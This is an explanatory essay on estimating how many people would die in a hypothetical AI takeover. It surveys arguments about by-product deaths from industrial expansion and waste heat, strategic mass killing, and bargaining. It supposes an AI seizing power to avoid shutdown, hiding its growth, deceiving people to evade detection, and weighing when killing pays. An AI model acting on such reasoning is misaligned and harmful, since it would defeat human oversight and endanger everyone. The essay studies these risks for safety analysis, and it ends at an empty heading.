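# How many people would die in an AI takeover, and would the AI choose to spare them?

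## What exactly is being estimated?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize effectively all power, against the intentions of the people who built them and outside the control of any human group. Nobody knows how likely this is, and researchers also disagree widely about what would happen to the people alive at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave their answer in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research finds near-certain death for everyone implausible and puts the expected toll nearer half of humanity. The gap comes partly from real disagreement about how such systems would behave and partly from people using the same words to answer different questions.

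### Takeover and the words around it

A takeover in this sense requires misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Minor cases already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which sat in the same place throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another case, an early chatbot told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, which its developers had not intended. An AI's "aims", or what it "cares about", are the outcomes its behavior steers toward, whether or not it has feelings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

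Many takeover scenarios involve superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Such a system would design drugs better than the best chemist and negotiate better than the best diplomat. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Greenblatt's definition of takeover doesn't require superintelligence. It would also include a takeover by many systems only somewhat more capable than humans, if they ended up with all the power.

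The definition excludes some events that a newspaper might call a takeover. If a general ordered an obedient AI to seize the capital, the AI would be doing what its user wanted, and the general would hold the power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) treats this as a separate danger that grows as AI becomes better at following instructions. The deaths it caused would belong to a different estimate. Greenblatt also excludes cases where AI systems acquire power by paying for it in deals with humans that the systems largely honor, and cases where digital successors of humans hold a fair share of the power. Because the honest deals include some of the gentlest handovers imaginable, someone who counted them as takeovers would report a lower average number of deaths, even with identical beliefs about the future.

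Disempowerment means that humans lose control of their future, whether or not they die. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several forms of it. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over individuals, for example by forcing them into work they would otherwise refuse, which Bales calls "domination". They might destroy people's capacity to build a decent life by cutting off food, shelter or company. Or humanity as a whole might lose its influence over the direction of civilization, which Bales calls "disenfranchisement". A takeover of this last kind need not kill anyone. People could be healthy, rich and free to spend their days as they like while machines make every decision about laws, land and what their grandchildren will inherit.

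*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2022) treats whether that town is a catastrophe as a separate question. Its argument first reaches the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, then needs another premise to conclude that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Popular usage of "doom" is looser, so a percentage given without a definition may or may not include the comfortable town. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a forum poll from December 2025, about four in five of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as "doom".

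### Three quantities that share a headline

Estimates in this field usually concern one of three numbers:

- the chance that a takeover happens at all;
- the chance of human extinction given that it happens;
- expected fatalities given that it happens, which is the share of living people killed, averaged over all the ways a takeover might go, with each weighted by its probability.

These quantities can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover. If one occurs, she thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone dies, a 30% chance that 60% of people die, and a 40% chance that almost nobody dies. The world has about 8.3 billion people.

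| What she might report | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | assumed | 20% |
| Chance of extinction, given takeover | assumed | 30% |
| Chance that most people die, given takeover | 30% + 30% | 60% |
| Expected fatalities, given takeover | 30% × 1 + 30% × 0.6 + 40% × 0 | 48% |
| Overall chance of extinction by takeover | 20% × 30% | 6% |
| Overall expected fatalities from takeover | 20% × 48% | 9.6%, or about 800 million people |

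A journalist could truthfully write that a forecaster sees a 6% chance of AI wiping out humanity, or that the same forecaster thinks an AI takeover would probably kill most people on Earth. The two descriptions would give readers very different impressions of her views.

The second and third quantities stand in a fixed relation. Write *e* for the chance of extinction given takeover, and *s* for the average share of people killed in those takeovers that leave survivors. Expected fatalities given takeover are then

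*D* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

For the invented forecaster, *e* is 0.3 and *s* is about 0.26, which again gives a *D* of 0.48. Since *s* cannot fall below zero, *D* is at least as large as *e*, and the gap between them depends on how many people die in takeovers that humanity survives. Forecasters with very different expectations can report the same *D*. Someone who thinks a takeover is equally likely to kill everyone or no one will report a *D* of 50%. So will someone who is certain that any takeover would kill exactly half of humanity, even though they put the chance of extinction at zero.

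Other forecasts give the probability that deaths will reach some threshold. A reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. Because two billion deaths and eight billion deaths both meet that threshold, calculating expected deaths from this probability requires further assumptions.

An estimate of the death toll can depend as much on which outcomes it averages over as on any belief about AI. *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, the expected toll across all outcomes is about 33%. Levin puts expected fatalities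 given takeover at around 89%, which matches 33 divided by 37 if takeovers are exactly the 37% of outcomes in which more than 1% of people die. But a takeover can also kill fewer than 1% of people. If such takeovers made up ten of the 63 percentage points, the expected toll given takeover would drop to 33 divided by 47, or 70%, while the expected toll across all outcomes would still be about 33%.

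### What counts as a death

Most disaster forecasts don't need to define "dead". But an AI with advanced technology might do unprecedented things to people, and a forecaster has to decide whether each of those things counts as death.

An upload is a running computer copy of a person's mind. No one has yet made one of a human being. Suppose an AI scanned everybody's brain, destroyed the bodies and ran the copies in pleasant surroundings. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a copy would be the same person. Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection. It does count if the person would still reject it on reflection, whether they object to the procedure itself or to the life that follows.

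Greenblatt applies a similar test to tampering with minds. People count as dead if an AI alters them without their informed consent and they would consider the change as bad as dying. They also count as dead if the change effectively turns them into someone else, as when an AI rewires every brain to approve of it. Greenblatt notes that survivors might face conditions as bad as death or worse without counting as dead, so a low death toll would not guarantee that they fare well.

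How much these rulings matter depends on how likely an AI is to upload people without their informed consent. In the comments under the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader imagined an AI that maneuvers people into choosing between death, a meager physical life and a far richer life as an upload. The reader thought most would choose the upload, but that this would be ambiguous consent at best, and that most people with their present values would consider the result closer to death. Another reader expected many religious people to fear uploading more than dying. Greenblatt replied that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would barely change the totals, because an AI willing to preserve people at all could keep their bodies alive with only slightly more resources. But if a forecaster expected a fifth of all takeovers to end in mass uploading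 against people's present wishes, the definition could change the estimated toll by up to twenty percentage points. Under a definition settled in the same thread, copies that an AI stores and never runs again count as dead.

Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human is dead, under the definition just given, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. This excludes cases where people make an informed choice to end their lives or become something no longer human, and catastrophes that would have happened anyway. It includes some cases where nobody dies early. If an AI prevented all further births but harmed nobody already living, the last human would die of old age within about a century, well inside the 300-year window. The formula for *D* leaves out such cases because it assumes that extinction kills everyone now alive.

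Tiny groups of survivors have the reverse effect. The outcomes listed in *Quick polls on AGI doom* include an AI that keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever, and one that shelters a thousand in a bunker until their descendants can repopulate the Earth. With a thousand survivors out of 8.3 billion, expected fatalities still round to 100%, but humanity is not extinct under Greenblatt's definition. Levin puts a small captive remnant in the same category as outright extinction, so the two forecasters' extinction figures measure slightly different events. In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt conceded that the details of what counts as extinction might matter a good deal, and said that uncertainty about them explained much of a revision to his own estimates.

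An estimate can also count either gross deaths, meaning everyone the takeover kills, or net deaths, which subtract the lives it saves. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, and an AI in control might cure many of the diseases responsible. In the milder scenarios, it could save more people than it killed, which would make the net figure negative. Levin means net deaths when he expects minimal losses from a well-behaved superintelligence.

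### Two routes to an estimate

A forecaster can estimate deaths given takeover in two ways. One is to ask what would kill people by default. Greenblatt lists three causes. The AI might kill people to gain or keep power. It might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Or people might die as a by-product of its other activities, especially industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth in mining, energy use and machinery. By-product deaths don't require hostility. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any malice toward ants.

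The other question is whether the AI would show deliberate restraint, meaning that it would give up something to keep people alive. Writers have proposed two kinds of motive. The AI might care slightly about humans, just enough to spend a tiny share of its resources, such as a billionth, on their survival. Or it might expect to gain from sparing them, either through payment from aliens it meets later or through acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do in return.

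Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* starts with the causes of death. Greenblatt goes through the same causes but makes the death toll depend heavily on whether the AI would choose to spare people, reasoning that an AI with effectively all power and no motive to spare anyone would end up killing everyone. A forecast has to consider both the causes of death and the AI's restraint, because an AI that later protected the survivors might already have killed a large part of humanity while taking power.

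## Why would an AI that is indifferent to people kill them?

An indifferent AI gives people's survival no weight. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that such an AI would not leave humanity alone. The essay builds on Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Many people conclude that an indifferent AI would leave humanity alone, because it would seem to have no reason to go out of its way to harm anyone.

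### Soares's argument

Living things store energy, so an AI could burn them as fuel and do whatever it was already doing a little sooner. Soares recalls that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that the figure is unchecked. If so, burning every living thing on Earth would provide a one-time gain of about ten days' worth of sunlight. That small head start could still matter to an AI that wants to reach other galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant ones permanently out of reach, and probes that leave earlier can get to more of them.

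Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have reason to consume Earth's biosphere even if it could mine asteroids. Earth holds a minute share of the solar system's energy, but the AI would still gain by taking living matter too, as long as that matter yields more energy than it takes to collect. Exploiting the Sun would also kill people. If an AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light, or took the Sun apart for its material, the Earth would freeze.

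Soares gives another reason, which is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could threaten the first even if people alone could not. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to secure every piece of infrastructure against an unknown rival, or to monitor billions of people trying to evade surveillance. Carl Shulman, a researcher, disagreed in the comments under the essay about how hard this would be. He pointed out that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

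Doubters often point out that humans could exterminate cows but don't. Soares replies that humans keep cows because nobody yet knows how to turn the same matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the automobile arrived. Damon Binder, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), notes that people used horses for farming and war until engines made them surplus, and that the economist Wassily Leontief expected human workers to become surplus too. People keep the remaining horses mostly because they enjoy having them. An AI might likewise trade with people while they were useful. But once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needed no payment, only some fondness for people would protect them.

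The comparison with horses illustrates why an indifferent AI wouldn't maintain a human population, but it doesn't show that people now alive would be killed. A horse population can shrink because owners breed fewer foals, without anyone killing a living animal. Humanity could dwindle to extinction in the same way, with almost nobody killed. To show that people now alive would be killed, Soares has to rely on his arguments about fuel, sunlight or the fear of a rival.

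The argument also rests on premises about the AI. More resources must help it achieve its goals. It must hold effectively all power, so that nobody can stop it or make it pay for what it takes. And it must give no weight to people. Suppose that *G* is what the AI gains by using something people need to live, *C* is the cost of taking it, and *V* is the value it places on their survival. It takes the thing whenever

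*G* > *C* + *V*.

If *V* is zero, the AI would kill people whenever *G* exceeds *C*, even slightly, so the vastness of the solar system does not protect people from a completely indifferent AI. If *V* is even slightly above zero, the outcome depends on how much *G* exceeds *C*, and critics of Soares think the difference is tiny.

Soares's argument in the essay covers only an AI that is completely indifferent to people. When commenters objected that an AI might care a little, Soares added a sentence at the top limiting the essay to an AI that was "truly indifferent to humanity". Soares also acknowledged that concluding that everyone will probably die requires a further argument that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. Soares believes this but offers only a few pointers in the essay to support it.

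### Why the habitat matters more than the body

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who put the chance of billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99% in a reply to Soares, thinks Soares emphasized the wrong mechanisms. Christiano expects that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill many people. He considers this much more important than a Dyson sphere, and easier to believe, and he considers the energy in the biosphere negligible. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also names industrial expansion as the probable cause of death if an AI has no motive to spare anyone. The possibilities he lists range from boiling the oceans to killing people who are mildly in the way.

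Human bodies would provide little fuel. If burning one released about 600 million joules, most of it from fat, burning all 8.3 billion people would yield about 5×10<sup>18</sup> joules, which the Earth absorbs from the Sun in around 40 seconds. An AI with no regard for people might still collect that energy, since even a small amount could be useful. But an AI with a use for it would also have uses for land, water, ore and electricity, and people would lose far more from the AI's use of those.

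A Dyson sphere that blocked the Sun would certainly kill everyone who depended on it for light and heat, but building one would require an industry much larger than any on Earth today. If the AI built up that industry on Earth first, it might well make the planet unlivable before the sphere blocked the Sun.

Ruining the habitat also takes less advanced technology. One commenter on Soares's essay objected that taking people apart for their atoms requires extremely efficient nanotechnology, which may never be possible. An AI could ruin the habitat just by greatly expanding the mining, manufacturing and power generation that already exist.

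By-product deaths could begin long before the climate changed much. Most people depend on other people and a great deal of machinery to grow, refrigerate and deliver their food. Binder calculates that an automated economy growing at its maximum rate would put its output into machinery, materials, energy and factories instead of consumer goods and services. In Binder's account, humans still own the machines and can divert some of the output to homes and meals, but after a takeover they could not. An indifferent AI would leave people only the farmland, fertilizer and fuel that it had no better use for.

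### How much industry would overheat the Earth?

Heat is the easiest by-product to quantify. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and as the physics blog Do the Math explains, the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so if industry adds heat, the surface warms until the outflow matches the inflow again. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates this warming for planets whose inhabitants keep increasing their energy use.

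This example illustrates their formula and is not a forecast. Suppose an AI keeps doubling energy use on the Earth's surface, using a source such as nuclear power, which releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average rate of 2×10<sup>13</sup> watts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square meter, or 340 when averaged over the whole globe, including the night side. About 30% reflects back into space, so Earth absorbs 238 watts per square meter, or 1.2×10<sup>17</sup> watts in total. This is about 6,000 times human energy use, which would have to double between 12 and 13 times for industrial heat to equal absorbed sunlight.

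The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If *r* is industrial heat divided by absorbed sunlight, and the Earth's average surface temperature starts at 288 kelvins (15°C), then

warming = 288 × [(1 + *r*)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1].

When industrial heat equals sunlight (*r* = 1), the warming is about 54°C, and the average surface temperature reaches roughly 69°C. Much less warming would endanger life. The table applies the formula to three danger thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier research, and to *r* = 1.

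| Warming | Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings needed | What might happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 9% | about 500 | 9 | Global collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is fast |
| 12°C | 18% | about 1,100 | 10 | Heat makes large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals |
| 42°C | 72% | about 4,300 | 12 | The atmosphere becomes so moist that the planet may lose much of its water |
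| 54°C | 100% | about 6,000 | 12.5 | Conditions are still worse |

Because waste heat keeps doubling, nearly all the warming comes at the end. After five doublings, energy use would be 32 times today's level, but waste heat would have warmed the planet by less than half a degree. Going from 6°C of warming to 54°C takes only three and a half doublings.

How many years this takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate. At 2% a year, roughly the average since the Industrial Revolution, 12.5 doublings take about 440 years. Binder expects far faster growth once machines can do all human work. He used the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly these industries could reproduce themselves with robots as their workforce. Without any new technology, output would double about once a year, or a little more slowly with construction delays, but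 still in well under two years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because about four-fifths of its output is consumed and additional factories would have no workers.

Binder expects a slower start, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and then again in two. If each later doubling took one to two years, the Earth would reach the last row of the table in roughly 15 to 30 years. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, puts the thermodynamic limit to growth about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence. The agreement is weak confirmation, because any such date depends mostly on the assumed growth rate.

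The formula ignores changes in the atmosphere, so Balbi and Lingam think it underestimates the warming. If better engineering somehow cut the machines' waste heat to a tenth, the AI would still reach the same temperature after three or four more doublings.

Solar power would reduce the warming more, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Panels add heat mainly by capturing light that would have reflected back into space. By the same formula, covering the whole planet in perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C, half as much as in the example. But that would leave nowhere to grow food.

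An AI could avoid heating the Earth by moving its industry into space, and at some point it would probably want to, because high temperatures make machines harder to cool. But an AI indifferent to people would limit the heat only to protect its equipment, and much ordinary machinery works at temperatures that would kill a person within hours. To spare people, the AI would have to move its industry earlier or keep the planet livable in some other way. Christiano and Greenblatt both think sparing people would take very few resources, but an AI that gave people no weight would not use even those for them.

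### Would the AI want to expand?

The discussion so far has been about an AI that wants as much industry as it can get. Greenblatt notes that it might not. It could be uninterested in growth, or it could dislike change for its own sake. An AI that mainly wanted to look after one archive or finish one calculation might have little use for industry beyond what that task required. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) conclude in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a capable AI need not seek power, because although resources and freedom of action can help a system complete a task, whether it seeks them depends on the system and the constraints on it.

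This is a sound objection to treating expansion as certain. It is weaker once a takeover has happened, because an AI content with very little would have had less reason to seize effectively all power. But some takeovers could be defensive. An AI that took control only to prevent its developers from shutting it down might want nothing more afterwards.

Greenblatt's main reply is that one AI's restraint may not matter if other AIs share power. If even some of them want fast industrial expansion, it will happen unless the AIs coordinate to prevent it or the others fight those that expand. Binder makes a similar argument about human governments. If one country bans a self-reproducing robot economy, another can build it and soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if the United States and China agreed on a ban, they would still have to stop every other country, and Binder expects that at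 least one would be willing to build it.

The reply doesn't work for a takeover by a single AI, because that AI's own preferences would decide the outcome. In the comments on Soares's essay, one reader complained that the phrase "the AI" assumes a single AI, which the reader called unlikely. Another answered that several AIs could agree to divide the biosphere and the Sun among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations. AIs that could coordinate to enforce a limit on industry could keep the Earth livable, but they could also use that ability to divide up the planet without fighting. If they didn't care about people, they would have no reason to choose the limit for people's sake.

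Greenblatt also doubts that a lack of interest in expansion would save many lives, because people might die as a side effect of whatever else the AIs were doing. He gives no examples, and this claim is harder to assess than the one about expansion. An AI with a goal tied to Earth could kill people even if it had no interest in the rest of the universe. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn the planet into a giant data center. But a few AIs occupied with small projects might leave most people enough room to live.

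### Could physical limits slow it down?

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding points out that most economists do not expect explosive growth, that scientific progress has slowed, and that many technologies cannot become even ten times more efficient. These points count against very fast growth that depends on new ideas. They count less against Binder's calculation, which assumes that the economy grows by copying existing equipment, without new technology. If machines cannot become much more efficient, producing more also takes more energy, which adds to the heat.

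Raw materials do not obviously limit growth either. Binder finds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Oil is the one resource he expects to run short. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures today, and that collectors in space could supply about a billion times more than that. An AI could therefore eventually build enough industry to produce far more heat than people could survive.

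Binder's case is weaker on whether any of this will happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. But the exact speed matters less for estimates of by-product deaths than for economics. An AI that doubled its energy use every ten years would still reach dangerous heat within about a century. If growth were slower, many people now alive would die of other causes first, and an AI would have more time to change course.

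### Would people be passive victims?

Levin objects to the idea that people would die incidentally as factories spread around them. He argues that humans would fight back, and that they would die passively in large numbers only if they lost all their power almost at once. In a gradual takeover, they would have years to notice what was happening to their farms and rivers.

By definition, humans can't resist effectively after a completed takeover, so Levin's objection applies mainly to the period before that. If industry expands while people can still sabotage it, the AI has a reason to kill them even if it doesn't need their land. Many of the deaths would then count as strategic killing, and the total number of deaths might not fall at all.

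A ruined habitat would also not necessarily kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for human extinction has to explain more than extreme harm, because people live in many places under different conditions, and some may adapt. At 12°C of warming, large parts of the Earth would be uninhabitable, but other parts would not. Even on a much hotter planet, a small population might survive in sealed, cooled shelters. But the shelters would need a continuing supply of electricity and materials, and an indifferent AI with complete control would leave those supplies alone only until it had a use for them.

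## How many people might an AI kill on purpose?

An AI could wipe out most of humanity through its industry without intending to kill anyone. It could also kill people deliberately, because their deaths would help it or because it wanted them dead. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify extinctions and near-extinctions by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who did: a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first that fits.

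In their example of unintentional extinction, robots win legal rights and take over most jobs. Farming then becomes a less profitable use of land than solar panels, and most people starve. In their example of intentional killing, two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. Between a few percent and half of humanity sides with them, and a large share of humanity dies in the war that follows. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs have built an economy that runs without people. Then the AIs use the biosphere, including people, as fuel and building material.

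Soares expects a merely indifferent AI to take that last step, so an AI could intend to kill people without hating humanity. Critch and Tsimerman also count an extinction as intentional if the killers meant to kill only some people but almost everyone died as a result. They borrow this from the law, which treats someone who tries to murder one person but kills a bystander instead as a murderer. Killings by states, companies or individuals affect estimates of deaths given an AI takeover only if AIs end up in power.

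### Killing to gain or keep power

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that the takeover itself might kill most people or almost no one, depending on what helps the AI. Mass killing could raise its chance of seizing power. If it had only partial control, killing most of the remaining people could also stop them from taking that control back.

The rule for an indifferent AI applies here with a different gain. Suppose an AI has a probability *p* of gaining and keeping control if it kills nobody, and a probability *q* if it carries out a plan of mass killing. If full control is worth *W* to it, the AI kills when

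(*q* − *p*) × *W* > *C* + *V*,

where *C* is the cost of carrying out the plan and *V* is the value it places on the lives. If the plan would provoke people into fighting harder, *q* could be lower than *p*. Even an AI that gave people no weight would then leave them alone for the time being.

The more likely an AI is to succeed without killing people, the less killing them can improve its chances. An AI with a 60% chance of success could gain up to 40 percentage points, while one with a 99.9% chance could gain at most a tenth of a point. Greenblatt therefore expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, since they would find it harder to make success very likely without killing. A commenter on the notes made the point more strongly, arguing that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole has to worry about missiles, sabotage or a competing AI. The commenter thought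 an AI could safely leave people alive only if its abilities had grown extremely fast, which Greenblatt considers unlikely.

A weaker AI might still need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, in which case killing them would destroy it too. An AI therefore has the strongest reason to kill when it can maintain its own machines but isn't yet sure of defeating humanity.

Slight care would do little to protect people from such an AI. An AI willing to give up a billionth of what it hopes to win to keep everyone alive would still kill everyone if that raised its chance of success by two in a billion. If killing everyone raised that chance by one percentage point, the AI would spare them only if it valued their lives at more than 1% of everything it stood to gain. Greenblatt also thinks that tiny amounts of care are unlikely to prevent strategic killing, although an AI with human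 survival among its top priorities might avoid it.

Greenblatt doubts, however, that mass killing would usually improve an AI's odds of taking over by much. An AI that gains power gradually can keep doing so, whereas killing large numbers of people would make the outcome less predictable and could provoke a stronger response. Greenblatt cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from the AI Futures Project. By the time the AIs in that story kill people, the killing makes almost no difference to whether the takeover succeeds, and at any earlier point it would have been a needless risk.

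The death toll also depends on how much each additional death would help the AI win. Greenblatt asks whether an AI would be more likely to win by killing 90% of people than by killing 30%. The people best able to stop an AI are a small minority. The world's armed forces, for instance, have fewer than 30 million active members, about a third of one percent of humanity. An AI that could target its opponents precisely might kill very few people, but one with only crude methods might kill billions to be sure of reaching the same opponents.

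### Failed attempts and rival AIs

An AI could kill many people and still fail to take over. Greenblatt includes deaths from a failed attempt in the takeover's toll if a later attempt succeeds. But if a failed attempt killed a billion people and the survivors then shut down advanced AI for good, estimates of deaths given takeover would exclude those deaths because no takeover would have happened. Greenblatt points out that safety measures too weak to prevent a takeover in the long run could still save lives by preventing some earlier attempts.

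The number of rogue AIs matters too. When a reader suggested that the power of the leading AI seemed more important, Greenblatt replied that different AIs would be in different situations, so one might gain from mass deaths even if most would not. If each rogue AI independently had a 5% chance of being in such a situation, the chance that at least one was would be about 40% with ten AIs and 92% with 50. The real chance would probably rise more slowly, because copies of the same model might reason alike.

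Another commenter argued that rivalry also makes a risky plan more attractive to an AI, because it may expect a competitor to strike first. The commenter feared that one of the AIs might provoke a nuclear war between human states. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people, with under a billion dying directly. The commenter accepted that their own, more pessimistic information about nuclear winter was probably out of date.

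If AIs fought each other, many people could die without being the enemy of either side. Critch and Tsimerman describe a war in which states program their drones to respond automatically whenever a rival crosses certain lines. Each response triggers another, and the machines keep fighting while the populations they were meant to defend die out. Humans set those lines, so this counts as killing by states, but misaligned AIs at war might show even less concern for bystanders. They would also have reason to attack the power supplies and factories that both their rivals and ordinary people depended on.

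### Are human coups a useful comparison?

Greenblatt's expectations about the takeover itself rest partly on human coups, which typically kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Greenblatt argues that plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed, and that the same would be true of an AI. Nobody in the discussion gave counts of coup deaths, so the comparison supports a lower estimate but not a specific number.

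Critics in the comments replied that coup leaders hold back because they want people to rule over. A general who killed the population would have no taxpayers, workers or soldiers, but an AI with enough robots would need none of them. Greenblatt answered that the rulers of countries rich in minerals also need very few citizens. Another commenter objected that those rulers still have to sell the minerals, and that mass murder would bring sanctions. An AI that didn't depend on trade wouldn't have to worry about sanctions, and killing almost everyone would rid it of an intelligent adversary. Greenblatt also accepted that the cases differ in an important way, because indiscriminate killing does little for human plotters but might help an AI.

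The critics are right that an AI wouldn't need subjects as coup leaders do. But coup leaders have another reason for restraint. Most people stay at home during a coup because waiting is safer than resisting, and if soldiers began killing people at random, those people would have much less to lose by fighting back. An AI would face the same problem as long as ordinary people could still harm it.

This makes the comparison more useful for the seizure of power than for what comes afterwards. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, around 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. Over the next five years the occupiers murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews. The bombing shows how few deaths it can take to gain control, but its death toll would have been a terrible guide to what the occupiers did next.

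### Compromise while the AI is still weak

An AI that needed people would have more reason to bargain with them than to fight. It might want them to build data centers or to defend it against other people. Greenblatt thinks killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of an AI takeover, human supporters help the AIs win the war.

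Political scientists often explain bargains between rivals by pointing out that war destroys some of what both sides want, so there is usually a division that each would prefer to fighting. But the stronger side will never give up more than it expects to lose by fighting. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of what both sides want. War is then worth 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5% of the total, to the AI, and it should accept any deal that leaves people with less than 14.5%. If it grew powerful enough to have a 99.99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 0.1%, it would refuse to leave people more than about 0.11%.

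A deal made in the first situation might therefore not last into the second. Both sides could foresee this, which would give people a reason to fight early and the AI a reason to hide how fast it was growing. People might get the AI to keep the deal if they could still punish it for breaking it, for example by destroying equipment it could not easily replace. But their ability to punish it would have to grow with the AI's capabilities, because a more capable AI could make spare equipment or remove the threat.

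Successful compromise doesn't lower Greenblatt's estimate of deaths given takeover, because his definition of a takeover excludes deals that the AIs largely honor. In the takeovers he counts, compromise mostly delays deaths. In the story about human supporters, the AIs keep the peace only as long as they need people to run the economy. Some delays could still save lives if, by the end, the AI could protect people using few resources and had some motive to do so.

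### Could an AI kill everyone?

A misaligned AI might have reason to kill everyone and still be unable to do it. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by Michael Vermeer, describes a study of this question, published in 2025, that he carried out with an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they counted any survivors as a failure.

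The RAND team examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they could not determine how likely one was to cause extinction. They also found that deliberate heating could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear how an AI would play a key part in it. Overall, they found that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI, but not impossible.

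In each scenario, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over important physical systems through the computers that run them;
- the ability to keep itself running without human maintenance;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection.

These requirements are a good reason to doubt that an AI could soon kill everyone in a single attack. If too many people died, the power stations and data centers the AI needs would stop working, and it would shut down.

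The study says much less about the number of deaths. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species. Such a disease would not count as extinction by the team's standard, but in a forecast of expected fatalities it would look almost the same. The survivors might also die out later. The RAND report warns that a much smaller population, living after the collapse of society, would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

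The finding is also weaker for an AI that has already taken over. By definition, it would hold effectively all power, so it would have little need to deceive anyone or hide its actions. If it could also maintain its own machines, the only thing missing from the list would be the objective. It could also keep trying if a first attack left scattered survivors. Even if it had only a 1% chance each year of killing the last of them, the chance that anyone was left after 300 years, the period Greenblatt uses to define extinction, would be about 5%. A superintelligence might also invent methods that the team did not consider, although nobody can check that claim in advance.

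The Sociable quotes the team's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone sought it. That conclusion does not rule out extinction through industrial expansion, because the team studied heating as a secret attack on a human-run world, not as waste heat from an economy that didn't need people.

An AI that killed only for advantage might not kill everyone. A few thousand people on remote islands would pose little threat, and once everyone else was dead the AI would gain little by finding them. Strategic killing could therefore cause an enormous number of deaths without causing extinction, whereas an AI that wanted humans dead for reasons other than advantage would keep searching for survivors.

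### Where might hostility come from?

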